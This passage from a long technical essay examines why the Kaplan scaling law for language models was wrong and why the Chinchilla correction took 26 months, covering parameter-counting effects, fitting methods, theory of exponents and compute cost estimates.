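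This made almost no difference to the law. Refitting Epoch AI's reconstructed data gave about 20 tokens per parameter with any of the three sets of counts. The ratio fell by 1.2 for each tenfold increase in computation with the printed sizes and by 0.6 with the standard formula, so the corrected counts made it slightly steadier.

Schaeffer and colleagues then distorted the counts on purpose, in four ways, and refitted the formula each time:

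- Multiplying every count by the same factor changed A and shifted the best ratio, but it left the exponents alone.
- Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters, up to about 40 million, moved α between 0.20 and 0.48. If β stays at 0.37, that moves a between about 0.65 and 0.43, with the high value coming from subtraction.
- Stretching or compressing the range of sizes, by raising each count to a power s relative to the average, changed α to about 0.35/s.
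- Random errors mostly made the estimates less certain.

The second and third distortions resemble OpenAI's method of counting, which leaves some parameters out of every model's total and stretches the range of sizes. In the models of Porian and colleagues, the range stretches from 174-fold to about 2,500-fold, which corresponds to s ≈ 1.5. By the formula above, that alone would raise an exponent of 0.51 to about 0.62.

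Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that practitioners can still rely on DeepMind's advice. Their tests support this only with respect to errors in counting parameters. They changed only the parameter counts and kept the measured losses, so the tests could not have detected a flaw in how DeepMind trained its models.

### A dispute about fitting parabolas

The other criticism concerns the IsoFLOP method, now the most popular way to estimate a. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* measures the bias from fitting parabolas to asymmetric curves, using noise-free artificial data for which the right answer is known. With DeepMind's published constants and model sizes from a sixteenth to 16 times the optimum, the parabolas underestimate the optimal amount of text by about 5 per cent at 10^24 FLOPs. If α and β differ by a factor of three, the shortfall is 23 per cent.

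Those errors matter little compared with the other uncertainties, but the effect on real data was larger. The researchers read Meta's Llama 3 results off its published graph and fitted them both ways. At Llama 3's budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, the parabolas gave an optimum with about 60 per cent more text than a direct fit of DeepMind's formula did. If the direct fit is right, following the parabolas wastes 6.5 per cent of the budget, or about 1.4 million dollars (90 per cent interval 0.4 to 2.9 million). On DeepMind's own runs, extrapolated to Chinchilla's budget, the waste was 38 per cent, or 12.5 per cent after they removed budgets with badly centred or nearly flat curves.

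They recommend fitting the formula directly, and give a reliable way to do it. Once α and β are fixed, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares finds the best values of those three at once. The program then searches over two numbers instead of five. In a five-way search, changing A or B near the best fit barely changes the error, so a program can easily stop too soon. DeepMind's fit had much the same problem, which also shows in the Epoch AI refit, where the standard error of B is more than half of B.

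The waste figures assume that DeepMind's formula is correct far beyond the measured range. Videau and colleagues found that the formula was not correct on their own larger runs, where the measured minima were a better guide. Fitting the formula directly uses the data more efficiently if the formula is correct, but fitting a parabola depends less on that assumption. There is currently no good reason to prefer one method in every case, so where their estimates differ by 60 per cent, a range reflects the uncertainty better than either estimate alone.

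### Why measured exponents are smaller than the classical ones

Classical learning theory predicts exponents for how error falls with the number of examples, without any training runs. Suppose a model has a fixed, finite number of parameters and can represent the true pattern. With n independent examples, the estimate of each parameter is off by about 1/√n. If the loss grows in proportion to that error, it falls as n^−0.5. If it grows with the square of the error, as it does close to a minimum, it falls as n^−1.

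Hestness and colleagues noted that this theory did not explain the much smaller exponents they had measured. In *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), Hutter made the same point about the exponents in later scaling laws and built a deliberately simple model that can produce a power law with any exponent.

The usual explanation is that language always contains more to learn. In a simple model, the k-th most common fact appears with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+s), and a learner knows a fact once it has seen it. After n examples, it has probably seen the facts with frequencies above 1/n, which are roughly the n^(1/(1+s)) most common. Its error is the total frequency of the facts it hasn't seen, which is proportional to n^(−s/(1+s)). With s = 0.5 the exponent is −0.33, and with s = 0.1 it is −0.09. The exponent therefore depends on the data, and a longer tail of rare facts brings it closer to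 zero.

The floor on the loss also makes exponents measured on the total loss look smaller. With Epoch AI's constants, the loss above the floor falls with compute C as C^−0.178. At a total loss of 3 nats, only 1.18 nats are above the floor, so the total falls as about C^−0.07 at that point.

*Neural Scaling Universality* argues for a quite different view, in which the exponents hardly depend on the data. It attributes them to three features of the models:

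- The softmax function, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, makes the loss fall as the −1/3 power of training time when the right answer is nearly certain.
- A model stores more features than it has dimensions. They interfere with each other, and the resulting error falls as 1/width.
- Successive layers make similar small corrections whose errors average out, so another part of the loss falls as 1/depth.

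If width and depth grow together, each grows as N^(1/3), so the loss from limited size falls as N^(−1/3). In training that never repeats text, the amount of data is roughly proportional to training time, so the loss from limited training falls as D^(−1/3). Because the two exponents are equal, a = 0.5.

Epoch AI's values, 0.35 and 0.37, are encouragingly close to a third. But the paper presents its account as a position that still needs testing, and its evidence for the width and depth rules is weaker than its evidence for the time rule. The account also has to explain sweeps whose fitted exponents are well below a third, such as the 0.29 and 0.23 that Hu and colleagues reported, though their runs determined the exponents poorly.

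### Models that can be solved mathematically

The value of a depends only on the ratio of α to β, so a theory can correctly predict a = 0.5 even if its values for both exponents are wrong.

That is what happens in the best-known proof. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws*, imagine data produced by an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, which takes d random numbers as input and gives a yes-or-no label. The learner is a similar network of finite width w, so it has about dw parameters. Its error has two sources: it has seen only T examples, and it is too narrow to copy the true network. Leaving out logarithmic factors and constants, they prove that the error is at most

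dK/T + K/w,

where K measures how many hidden units matter in the true network. Taking computation to be C = dwT, one can replace T with C/(dw), which turns the bound into d²wK/C + K/w. The first term grows with w and the second shrinks. They balance when dw = √C, so the best number of parameters grows as C^0.5, and so does the amount of data.

Both terms fall with an exponent of −1, about three times as steep as the exponents DeepMind measured. The result depends on the two terms falling at the same rate, so that doubling the width halves one and doubling the data halves the other. It also applies to an upper limit on the error, which Jeon and Van Roy conjecture, but do not prove, is close to the true error. Their learner uses perfect Bayesian inference to draw every possible conclusion from its data, so nothing in the proof corresponds to a learning rate, a batch size or a warmup.

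Their earlier paper, *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), reached a similar result nine months after DeepMind's. It adds that the model should get a larger share of the computation as the input gets longer or more complex.

*4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (Paquette, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) does include the training process, using a linear model. The data have many components. The j-th component has typical size j^−p and affects the target with weight j^−q. A random matrix compresses the data into m features, and the model learns one parameter per feature by stochastic gradient descent (repeated small steps based on a few examples at a time), using each example once. For a fixed batch size, computation is the number of steps times m.

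The best m depends on p and q. When q > p > 0.5, two sources of error matter most after r steps. The random choice of examples adds about r^(−2+1/(2p)), and the random compression adds about r^(−1+1/(2p))/m. These are equal when r = m, so the number of steps should grow in proportion to the number of parameters. This gives a = 0.5 for all p and q in this range.

That holds over a large part of the range of p and q, and Paquette and colleagues suggest that it could be universal, though even their own model has exceptions. If q lies between 0.5 and p, the noise matters less and a = q/(p+q), which is below 0.5. With p = 1 and q = 0.7, it is 0.41. Nobody knows which values of p and q, if any, describe language. Paquette and colleagues also note that a different training algorithm might change the result where noise matters.

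Their model also allows a test of DeepMind's methods against a known answer. In a case where theory gives exactly 0.5, the envelope of training curves gave 0.508 and the IsoFLOP method gave 0.525. The methods work, but they can differ by about 0.02 without any special cause. Paquette and colleagues also found that the exponents were still changing at the largest sizes they could reach in a day on one high-end GPU, and they offer this as a warning about laws fitted to small experiments.

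### What OpenAI's numbers could have shown in 2020

Pearce and Song stress that they found the main cause using only information in the two original papers. But one of those papers is DeepMind's, and their derivation starts from its formula. The Epoch AI refit and the robustness tests also use DeepMind's runs, so none of this work shows that OpenAI's data alone would have been enough.

The conversion can also be run in the other direction, using only what OpenAI published in January 2020. OpenAI's formula for the learning curves gives the loss in terms of n and the number of training steps. OpenAI's larger vocabulary makes ω about 77,000. If we keep the formula but count the computation for all N parameters, the best model size no longer follows a single power law. In terms of all parameters, the exponent is 0.36 at n = 1 million, 0.41 at 10 million, 0.56 at 100 million and 0.65 at 1 billion,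 and it averages about 0.46 over OpenAI's whole range of models.

An analyst who did this in 2020 could have drawn a line through the whole range and concluded that model size and data should grow at similar rates, or looked at the largest models, where embeddings hardly matter, and concluded that OpenAI was nearly right. The second conclusion follows the formula more closely, because the exponent approaches 0.68 as models grow. Embeddings make up less than 1 per cent of a model the size of GPT-3, so correcting the count would barely have changed the growth rates the formula gives for larger models.

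Leaving out embeddings produces a false exponent near 0.73 if DeepMind's formula is true, and including them produces a false one near 0.46 if OpenAI's is true. Converting between the two counts therefore can't show which formula is true. Deciding between them requires the losses of well-trained models of different sizes, which OpenAI's graphs didn't contain for short runs.

The warmup problem was visible, though. Porian and colleagues point out that in one of OpenAI's own graphs, the best number of steps at many budgets was close to or below the length of the warmup. A careful reader could have noticed that many of the supposedly best runs had stopped before reaching their full learning rate. That reader could have thrown those points out, but could not have calculated what the losses would have been with a shorter warmup.

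Theory would not have settled the matter either. Assuming the same classical exponent for model size and data gives a = 0.5. But the measured exponents were already known to be far from the classical ones, and the proofs that favour 0.5 came after DeepMind had published its answer. An analyst in 2020 still had good reason to doubt that 0.73 would hold for much larger models, based on the graphs together with the exponents of Rosenfeld and colleagues and the conflict OpenAI had found between its own laws for data and computation. Replacing 0.73 with 0.5 would have required training new models, though they could have been small.

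## How much computation the correction needed

Correcting the Kaplan law required new training runs, and the computation they needed depended on how much certainty a laboratory wanted. Measuring the exponent on small models takes less than a thousandth of the computation used to train Gopher. DeepMind's experiments took nearly a fifth of Gopher's computation and gave its researchers a prediction they were willing to act on. Training Chinchilla took about as much computation as training Gopher.

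### The costs compared

| Work | FLOPs | PF-days | Share of Gopher's 5.76 × 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porian's sweep of optimiser settings, cheapest version in hindsight | 1.44 × 10^19 | 0.17 | 0.0025% |
| Porian's tuned experiment | 1.54 × 10^20 | 1.8 | 0.027% |
| Porian's sweep of optimiser settings, as run | 2.04 × 10^20 | 2.4 | 0.035% |
| Tuned experiment and sweep together | 3.58 × 10^20 | 4.1 | 0.062% |
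| One standard OpenAI run, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10^21 | 14 | 0.2% |
| DeepMind's two-model comparison | 2 × 10^21 | 23 | 0.35% |
| Porian's whole project | 3.03 × 10^21 | 35 | 0.53% |
| DeepMind's whole sweep (estimate) | 1.05 × 10^23 | 1,200 | 18% |
| Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10^23 | 6,800 | 102% |

The tuned experiment and its sweep together come to about 1/1,600 of Gopher, and to less than a third of one standard OpenAI run at the largest size. (The shares depend a little on how one counts Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues also give 6.3 × 10^23 FLOPs from a more careful calculation.)

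The tuned experiment needed little compute partly because it used a constant learning rate, so a single run gave results at several budgets. With the learning rate decayed separately for each budget, the experiment took 2.99 × 10^20 FLOPs, nearly twice as much. Porian and colleagues excluded from both totals the runs that turned out not to matter, such as those with more than 100 tokens per parameter.

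The sweep could have used much less compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute for a run grows with the square of the model's size, so a run with 221 million parameters takes 15 times as much as one with 57 million. The group found afterwards that sweeping only models up to 57 million parameters, and using a simple rule for β2, would have led to similar settings.

DeepMind's total has to be an estimate, which one can build from the design of the experiments:

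1. The IsoFLOP runs used nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOPs. If the budgets were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, one run at each comes to 5.5 × 10^21. Assuming ten model sizes per budget, that part cost 5.5 × 10^22.
2. For the envelope of training curves, each model had four runs, the longest 16 times the shortest. Together the four cost about 1.6 times the longest. Suppose the longest run with 10 billion parameters used 200 billion tokens, and that each smaller model had half the parameters and half the tokens of the one before. All the sizes together then cost 2.6 × 10^22, or twice that if the runs were twice as long.
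3. The total is between 0.8 and 1.1 × 10^23 FLOPs.

This agrees well with a published estimate of 1.05 × 10^23 floating-point operations for DeepMind's scaling experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the computation behind 36 advances in pre-training by adding up the runs in the original papers. The figure for DeepMind must exclude Chinchilla, which alone took more than five times as much.

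The runs at the largest budget used more than half the computation in the IsoFLOP experiments, while those at the five smallest budgets, up to about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOPs, together used 4 per cent.

### Chips and days

Porian and colleagues' whole project used 3.03 × 10^21 FLOPs and took 22,300 GPU-hours on A100s, which NVIDIA introduced in 2020. That is about 3.3 × 10^18 FLOPs per GPU per day. By the 6ND count, DeepMind got 3.2 × 10^18 FLOPs per day from each of the older TPUv3 chips that trained Gopher, so 3.2 × 10^18 is a reasonable daily rate for either chip.

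At that rate, the tuned experiment and its sweep take 112 accelerator-days, or two weeks on one eight-GPU machine. DeepMind's two-model comparison takes about 625 accelerator-days, or ten days on 64 chips. DeepMind's whole sweep takes about 33,000, or eight days on all 4,096 chips used to train Gopher, and training Chinchilla takes 184,000.

The smaller figures look ordinary beside other research from the time. Barnett estimates that an academic group in Britain used 1.37 × 10^20 FLOPs in 2019 to develop RMSNorm, a way of keeping the signals inside a network at a steady scale. In February 2020, three weeks after the Kaplan law came out, an industry paper introduced SwiGLU, a component that many later models adopted. The paper's experiments used 5.6 × 10^20 FLOPs, more than Porian's tuned experiment and sweep combined.

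A university group could therefore have done the computation needed to measure the corrected exponent in 2020, and OpenAI could have done it with about 1/880 of the computation it used to train GPT-3. This considers only computation, and assumes that someone knew which experiment to run and would have believed the result.

### What it helped to know in advance

Porian's group knew in advance that the exponent should be about 0.5. They tuned every small model at 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio they hoped to recover. They could also compare OpenAI's settings with DeepMind's to see what to change, which nobody could do in 2020 because there was no second result.

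A less informed search would have needed more computation. Tuning at up to 80 tokens per parameter instead of 20 makes each run four times as long, so the sweep would take 8.2 × 10^20 FLOPs. A team with ten possible causes to test (the warmup, the batch size, the shape of the decay, the dataset and so on) might repeat the tuned experiment once for each, which adds 1.5 × 10^21. With the main experiment, the total is about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOPs, or only 0.4 per cent of the computation used to train Gopher.

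Porian's project logged a total of 3.03 × 10^21 FLOPs, but this figure is of limited use for estimating how much computation went into false starts. The experiments described in the paper add up to about 2.9 × 10^21 FLOPs: three sets of runs with fixed schedules and one with matched decay on each of two datasets, the sweep, a reproduction of OpenAI's adjusted law, and 13 runs of the largest model. The remainder is probably too small to include many abandoned ideas.

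Knowing when to stop looking for errors is a harder problem. A team in 2020 that suspected only the batch size would have got an exponent near the 0.717 that Porian's group found with OpenAI's parameter count and warmup. Because that is close to Kaplan's 0.73, the team would probably have concluded that the Kaplan law was right.

Still, a team could have recognised some of the corrections without knowing the right exponent. At small budgets, shortening the warmup and tuning the optimiser each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats, a large improvement in this field, so any team looking for better small models would have kept both changes. Counting the output layer doesn't lower the loss, but it follows from arithmetic. Porian and colleagues also found that a power law with a floor predicted the loss at larger budgets only when they had tuned the settings for each model size. A team could have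 used this to test its own settings.

The group used a few tools that didn't exist in January 2020, including a 2021 method for encoding word positions and a main dataset from 2023. The exponent probably depends on neither, since the older style of web text gave a similar value, but a team with 2020 methods might have had noisier curves.

### Trusting a long extrapolation

The largest budget in Porian's experiments was 2.56 × 10^19 FLOPs, and Gopher's was 22,500 times as large. When extrapolated to Gopher's budget, exponents of 0.50 and 0.73 give model sizes that differ by a factor of ten, so even a rough measurement could be enough to distinguish them. The ends of the group's interval on OpenWebText2, 0.49 and 0.54, give sizes that differ by a factor of only 1.65.

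Those intervals assume a straight line. If the frontier bends, as Hoffmann and colleagues found, a line fitted to small runs can be off by more than the intervals allow. The bend they found is further evidence against the Kaplan law, because it means the best models at large budgets are even smaller. But nobody could have known the direction of the bend in 2020 from small runs alone. A defender of the Kaplan law could have replied that tiny models are unrepresentative and that the exponent would rise towards 0.73 with scale.

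Larger runs are the obvious answer to that, but the compute they need grows quickly. With DeepMind's design and ten models per budget, the IsoFLOP runs together use about 18 times the largest budget. If the largest budget is a thousandth of the target run's, they use nearly 2 per cent of the target run's compute, and if it is a hundredth, they use 18 per cent. DeepMind's largest budget was about 1/190 of Gopher's, and its IsoFLOP runs used roughly 10 per cent of Gopher's compute.

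A cheaper check is to train the two models that the rival laws recommend at one intermediate budget, as DeepMind did at 10^21 FLOPs. The trouble is that its formula predicts a gap of only 0.015 nats there, so the cost depends on how much the loss varies between repeated runs. For a gap twice its standard error:

| Standard deviation between runs | Pairs of runs needed | Total FLOPs | Share of Gopher |
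|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 nats (Porian, RefinedWeb) | 1 | 2 × 10^21 | 0.35% |
| 0.01 nats (Porian, OpenWebText2) | 4 | 8 × 10^21 | 1.4% |
| 0.02 nats (roughly OpenAI's figure) | 14 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 5% |

A single pair of training runs at 10^22 FLOPs each would use 2 × 10^22 FLOPs, and the predicted gap in loss grows to about 0.036 nats. A laboratory planning a run the size of GPT-3 or Gopher could have run either check, though the compute required was no longer trivial.

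Laboratories have continued to run scaling experiments for reassurance. Barnett estimates that Meta's experiments for Llama 3 used 6.6 × 10^22 FLOPs, more than half as much as DeepMind's. But that was under 0.2 per cent of the computation used to train the final model, compared with 18 per cent for Chinchilla. By 2024 the method had a track record, and Meta was willing to extrapolate 20 times as far as DeepMind had.

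### Staking a large run on the result

Even a laboratory that trusted the small runs would have needed a full-size model to prove the correction was right. DeepMind needed only one more full-size run, because Gopher already existed for comparison. A laboratory starting from nothing would have had to train both models.

Under the Kaplan law, Chinchilla was much too small for its compute budget. In OpenAI's learning-curve formula, the loss of a compute-optimal model is about 10 per cent above what the same model would reach with unlimited training. That limit is higher for smaller models, in proportion to N^−0.077, where N is the number of parameters. So a model with less than about 29 per cent of the optimal size can never match the optimal model's loss, however much text it trains on. For Gopher's budget, the law's optimal size is about 485 billion parameters, and Chinchilla has 14 per cent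 of that. Someone who believed the formula would have expected the run to fail, and a two-week experiment on models with fewer than a billion parameters might not have changed their mind.

The possible saving was large, though. By DeepMind's formula, a well-allocated run could match Gopher's loss with 1.6 × 10^23 FLOPs, about a third of the 5.0 × 10^23 that 6ND gives for Gopher. With Epoch AI's corrected constants, the figure is 2.5 × 10^23, or half. The saving on this one model is 2.5 to 3.4 × 10^23 FLOPs, at least 700 times the compute used for the tuned experiment and its sweep. Those small runs were worth doing even if they had well under a 1 per cent chance of changing the plan.

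It is less clear that DeepMind's whole sweep was worth the computation. For a laboratory planning only one model of Gopher's size, the sweep could be expected to save as much computation as it used only if the chance of finding and using such a saving was at least 30 to 40 per cent. Before anyone had evidence against the Kaplan law, a chance that high would have been a bold estimate. A small experiment that cast doubt on the law could have justified the full sweep.

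### The computation behind other advances

DeepMind's sweep used an unusually large amount of computation for its time. Among the advances on Barnett's list with an estimate of total computation, none published before March 2022 used as much, though six later ones did. Nine of the 36 advances needed a negligible amount, mostly because they made an existing calculation faster without changing its result. About half of the list would have been possible with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2. Excluding the negligible cases, the computation used per advance grew about 2.5-fold a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.9 to 3.4.

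These figures count only the experiments in the published papers. They omit failed attempts and most later tests at larger scale, so the total computation used was higher. They also don't show how much computation an advance required, because researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to use fewer. For example, with the benefit of hindsight, Porian's tuned experiment and sweep recovered the Chinchilla law's exponent using about 1/290 of the computation DeepMind used.

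### How much efficiency the new law brought

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates the gain by assuming that DeepMind's formula is correct. For each budget, it calculates the loss of a model sized by the Kaplan law, then how much less computation a well-allocated model needs to reach the same loss. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, the paper's figure for a typical notable model of 2023, the well-allocated model needs 3.7 times less. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 16 per cent of the 3,360-fold gain in efficiency that the paper estimates for 2012 to 2023. Most of the rest comes from the move from LSTMs to transformers.

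The figure of 3.7 is probably too high, because the study's version of the Kaplan law gives every model a size 1.66 times too large. The last column below repeats the calculation with C_min equal to half of C.

| Budget (FLOPs) | Gain by the published formula | Gain with C_min |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.2 times | 1.0 times |
| 10^21 | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7 times | 2.2 times |
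| 10^23 | 7.3 times | 3.9 times |
| 5.76 × 10^23 | 14 times | 7 times |

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates the gain in computation at 1.75 times for models of GPT-2's scale and 4 times for models of PaLM's. It compares the lowest loss under OpenAI's formula with the lowest loss under DeepMind's. Since the two groups measured loss on different text with different vocabularies, part of the difference may not come from allocation.

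Both studies assume that laboratories followed the Kaplan law, but the models those laboratories built were smaller than it recommended. For Gopher as DeepMind trained it, the gain is the factor of two to three calculated above.

All these estimates agree that the gain is small at small budgets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that improvements of this kind are hard to identify before someone commits a lot of computation. That is true of a direct comparison between the two recipes, because at 10^20 FLOPs they lead to nearly the same model, and training both would show almost no difference. But the exponent, which describes how the best model size changes with the budget, can be measured with less computation. Porian's group measured it below 3 × 10^19 FLOPs. A team that had done so in 2020 would have found a different exponent but would not have produced a better model.

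## Where the twenty-six months went

OpenAI published the Kaplan law on 23 January 2020, and DeepMind published the Chinchilla law 796 days later, on 29 March 2022. The price of computation can't explain most of that gap, because a small team could have measured the corrected exponent in 2020 with a few weeks of computing. Some of the dates below for the steps in between come from the laboratories' papers, and the rest are inferences from how long the work must have taken.

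### A partly inferred calendar

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2020 | OpenAI publishes the Kaplan law | Documented |
| By April 2020 | OpenAI starts training GPT-3 | Inferred |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes GPT-3 | Documented |
| October 2020 | OpenAI publishes similar exponents for images, video and mathematics | Documented |
| November 2020 | DeepMind has its MassiveText collection | Documented |
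| November and December 2020 | DeepMind trains Gopher for 38 days | Documented |
| Between November 2020 and January 2022 | DeepMind begins its sweep of over 400 models | Inferred |
| December 2021 | DeepMind publishes Gopher | Documented |
| By mid-February 2022 | DeepMind starts training Chinchilla | Inferred |
| 29 March 2022 | DeepMind publishes the Chinchilla law | Documented |

GPT-3 was trained too early to benefit from any correction. *Carbontracker* (2020), a paper on the energy used in training, converts GPT-3's computation to about 28,000 days on a single V100 GPU running at peak speed, but real training is much slower. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, measured older GPUs at 25 to 35 per cent of their peak on small transformers, and very large models usually lose more time to communication between chips. At 15 to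 35 per cent of peak, GPT-3 would have needed 20 to 45 days on 4,096 GPUs. Evaluation and writing would have taken a few more weeks, so training must have started by April 2020, possibly before the Kaplan law was public. All ten researchers behind that law also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, so the people who best knew the law's weak points were presumably busy with a much bigger project that spring.

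Rae and colleagues trained Gopher for 38 days in November and December 2020. They date MassiveText, its training data, to November 2020, so training must have begun almost as soon as the text was ready. They published their paper in December 2021, nearly a year after the model was complete. They spent part of that year on work that needed the finished model, including tests on 152 tasks, experiments with dialogue, and attempts to make it run more efficiently.

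Hoffmann and colleagues give no starting date for their sweep, but it can't have begun before November 2020, because the main runs used MassiveText. In an appendix, they report changing the mixture of sources to allow for Chinchilla's longer training, and they give the same new mixture for "all scaling runs". Taken literally, this means they already expected to train on much more text when the sweep began, but the sentence may just be loosely written.

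The sweep had to come before Chinchilla's training, which therefore sets its latest possible date. Chinchilla's model card gives only the month of publication, March 2022, so the training dates have to be estimated. With as many chips as Gopher, training would have taken about 45 days. DeepMind also had some newer TPUv4 chips, which ran a standard transformer about 1.5 times as fast as TPUv3 in measurements by Patterson and colleagues, and these would have cut the time to about 30 days. If tests and writing took another two to four weeks, training began between mid-January and mid-February 2022 at the latest. More than 400 training runs usually take a team months to plan and finish, so the sweep seems much more likely to have started in 2021 than in January 2022.

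### How long the training had to take

Even the longest runs in the sweep were fairly short. The most text any run used was 500 billion tokens. At the largest IsoFLOP budget, a model trained on that much text would have about 1 billion parameters and take around 940 chip-days at Gopher's speed, or 15 days on 64 chips. The 10-billion-parameter runs used more computation. If the longest of them used 200 billion tokens, it took 3,750 chip-days, or 15 days on 256 chips.

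DeepMind could have finished that last run in four days on one pod of 1,024 chips. Rae and colleagues explain that a model needs to be split between machines in a more complicated way only when it outgrows a pod, so these mid-sized runs were comparatively easy to set up. They could also run side by side. The whole sweep would take about 32 days on a single pod, or 8 days on the 4,096 chips that trained Gopher.

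Training Gopher, the sweep's models and Chinchilla one after another therefore required between 76 and 115 days, or 10 to 14 per cent of the 796 days. This assumes that chips were available whenever the team wanted them, though a company's researchers normally have to queue. Even if queuing and failed runs tripled the total, more than half of the 796 days would be left.

### Delays in publication

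DeepMind must have known the corrected ratio before March 2022, because it used that ratio to choose Chinchilla's size. Based on the dates above, it knew at least six weeks before it told anyone else, and quite possibly several months. OpenAI also had its result for some time before January 2020, so the time between the two discoveries could have been longer or shorter than the 26 months between the publications. Another laboratory could have found the ratio and kept it secret, since a way to get the same model for half the computation would give a company an advantage over its competitors.

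The delay in publishing Gopher probably mattered more. Gopher's loss was higher than the trend from the smaller models predicted, which was the best public hint that large models needed more text. DeepMind had finished training Gopher by the end of 2020, but outsiders first saw this result in December 2021, so for almost a year only DeepMind could study it.

In February 2022, DeepMind published a study of scaling in models that use only some of their parameters for each token. It trained every model on the same number of tokens, as OpenAI had done. Nineteen of the 22 people on the Chinchilla paper had also worked on that study, and a few weeks later Hoffmann and colleagues warned that its fixed token count might understate the benefits of such models. The experiments were probably designed much earlier, but the design stayed in use after the people using it had reason to doubt it.

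### What the participants have said

Four of the Chinchilla team gave the most direct account in April 2022, when they wrote on DeepMind's website that the field had been improving models mainly by adding parameters. They added, "We also pursued this line of research at DeepMind". In the paper, the full team blamed a "race to train larger and larger models" for leaving those models well short of what the same computation could achieve. Twenty of the team's 22 members had worked on Gopher, but they didn't say what made them go back to the question.

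The Gopher paper is better evidence of what people believed at the time because it predates the published correction. Rae and colleagues credited Kaplan and colleagues with a power law relating loss to model size, and wrote that GPT-3 had realised the predicted gains "in practice". They evidently thought GPT-3 confirmed the scaling laws, though it had barely tested how to divide compute between parameters and training text.

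Arthur Mensch, one of the Chinchilla paper's lead researchers, later co-founded the French company Mistral. In a 2024 interview with the podcast 20VC, he said that one can try to predict how well a model will perform, but "at the end of the day, you need to try it out." He was talking about research in general, but the remark fits DeepMind's decision to spend a Gopher-sized budget on checking its own forecast. Mensch also said he had learned "the hard way at DeepMind" that a team of five is faster than a team of 50. He connected that lesson with a later project, not with Gopher or Chinchilla, though the Gopher paper has 80 authors.

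### Expensive runs and scarce chips

The simplest explanation of the delay, that nobody could afford to train a giant model twice, is incomplete. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that laboratories can usually train such models only once, and they gave cost as their reason for not repeating Chinchilla's training. That explains why nobody compared two model sizes at GPT-3's budget, but not why nobody did so at a thousandth of that budget. If anything, the more a company is about to spend on a single attempt, the more it should want to spend on small experiments first.

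A shortage of hardware is also a weaker explanation than it looks. A few dozen chips would have been enough for the small experiments. DeepMind's full sweep needed far more, but that many chips existed from the start. Meena, a medium-sized chatbot from DeepMind's sister company Google, came out in early 2020, around the same time as the Kaplan law. It had 2.6 billion parameters, and Patterson and colleagues put the electricity for training it at 232 megawatt-hours. They measured an average of 283 watts per TPUv3 chip. If Meena's data centre had the same 11 per cent overhead as Google's site in Iowa, the training took about 31,000 chip-days, nearly as many as the 33,000 I estimate for DeepMind's whole sweep.

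Few organisations had enough chips to run the large test, and those few had other uses for them. Without that test, a university group that found the right exponent might have struggled to convince anyone.

Energy use was another reason to try smaller models, and it didn't depend on either law. Patterson and colleagues pointed out in April 2021 that most companies use more energy running a model than training it. If training takes 10 per cent of the total and running takes 90, then doubling the energy for training still lowers the total if it cuts the energy for running by 20 per cent. Training a smaller model for longer is an obvious way to get that saving. Patterson and colleagues were looking specifically for ways to save computation, yet the opportunities highlighted in their abstract are sparse models, cleaner locations, and better data centres and chips.

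### Waiting for text

The supply of text was a real constraint on a full-scale test. Chinchilla needed 1.4 trillion tokens, and DeepMind didn't have MassiveText until ten months after the Kaplan law. Training on that many tokens with the text OpenAI had used in 2020 would have required a lot of repetition.

Raw text in such amounts was not new. Rae and colleagues mention a 2007 model that learned from two trillion tokens by counting short sequences of words. The time went into filtering the text, removing duplicates, and choosing the mixture. Rae and colleagues found in tests that successive stages of this cleaning improved the models. I don't know how much faster a determined team could have done it.

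There was enough text to measure the exponent, though. C4, the web collection on which DeepMind later repeated part of its analysis, was available by 2020 and holds 182 billion tokens by DeepMind's count. The best model at DeepMind's largest IsoFLOP budget needs only about 100 billion. A shortage of text also can't explain DeepMind's delay after November 2020, because Gopher used only about an eighth of the company's text.

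### A question that seemed closed

Kaplan and colleagues had tested learning-rate schedules and found that the choice hardly mattered. In October 2020 a second OpenAI paper reported exponents near 0.7 for several other kinds of data. Someone reading both papers in 2021 would have seen a law fitted to model sizes spanning six orders of magnitude, an apparent replication, and a report that the most obvious worry, the learning-rate schedule, had been checked. I think this explains a good deal of the delay, though the evidence is circumstantial. The replication came from the same laboratory and mostly used the same method, so it supported the law less than it seemed to.

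Doubting the schedule test would have helped only by accident. Porian and colleagues later found that careful learning-rate decay isn't essential to the Chinchilla law. A team that distrusted the test and changed only the decay would have got an exponent nearly as high as before.

DeepMind trained separate runs of different lengths because of its suspicion about the decay, and it also happened to count all the parameters and use larger models. Its recipe for the Gopher family had a shorter warmup of 1,500 steps. For the smaller models, that was about 375 million tokens, a quarter of OpenAI's 1.57 billion. If the sweep kept that warmup, DeepMind removed much of one of OpenAI's errors without having identified it.

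After March 2022, researchers soon confirmed that the Chinchilla law gave better models, but when Porian and colleagues studied its disagreement with the earlier law in 2024, it was still unclear whether the cause was the architecture, the training, the data or the analysis. They and Pearce and Song published explanations about 27 months after DeepMind's paper. Explaining the mistake had therefore taken slightly longer than correcting it, even though the experiments cost very little compared with DeepMind's. Somebody had to decide that the question was worth several months of work; chips weren't the obstacle. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because an explanation was less valuable once everyone had the better law, whereas a correction before 2022 was worth a great deal, though hardly anyone knew it at the time.

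### Progress without the correction

Larger models also kept getting better, so there was no failure to investigate, even though the models were several times too large. Gopher beat the best earlier language models on about 81 per cent of the tasks where a comparison was possible. Forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach 57.1 per cent by June 2022, but Gopher had already scored 60.0 per cent in a paper from December 2021.

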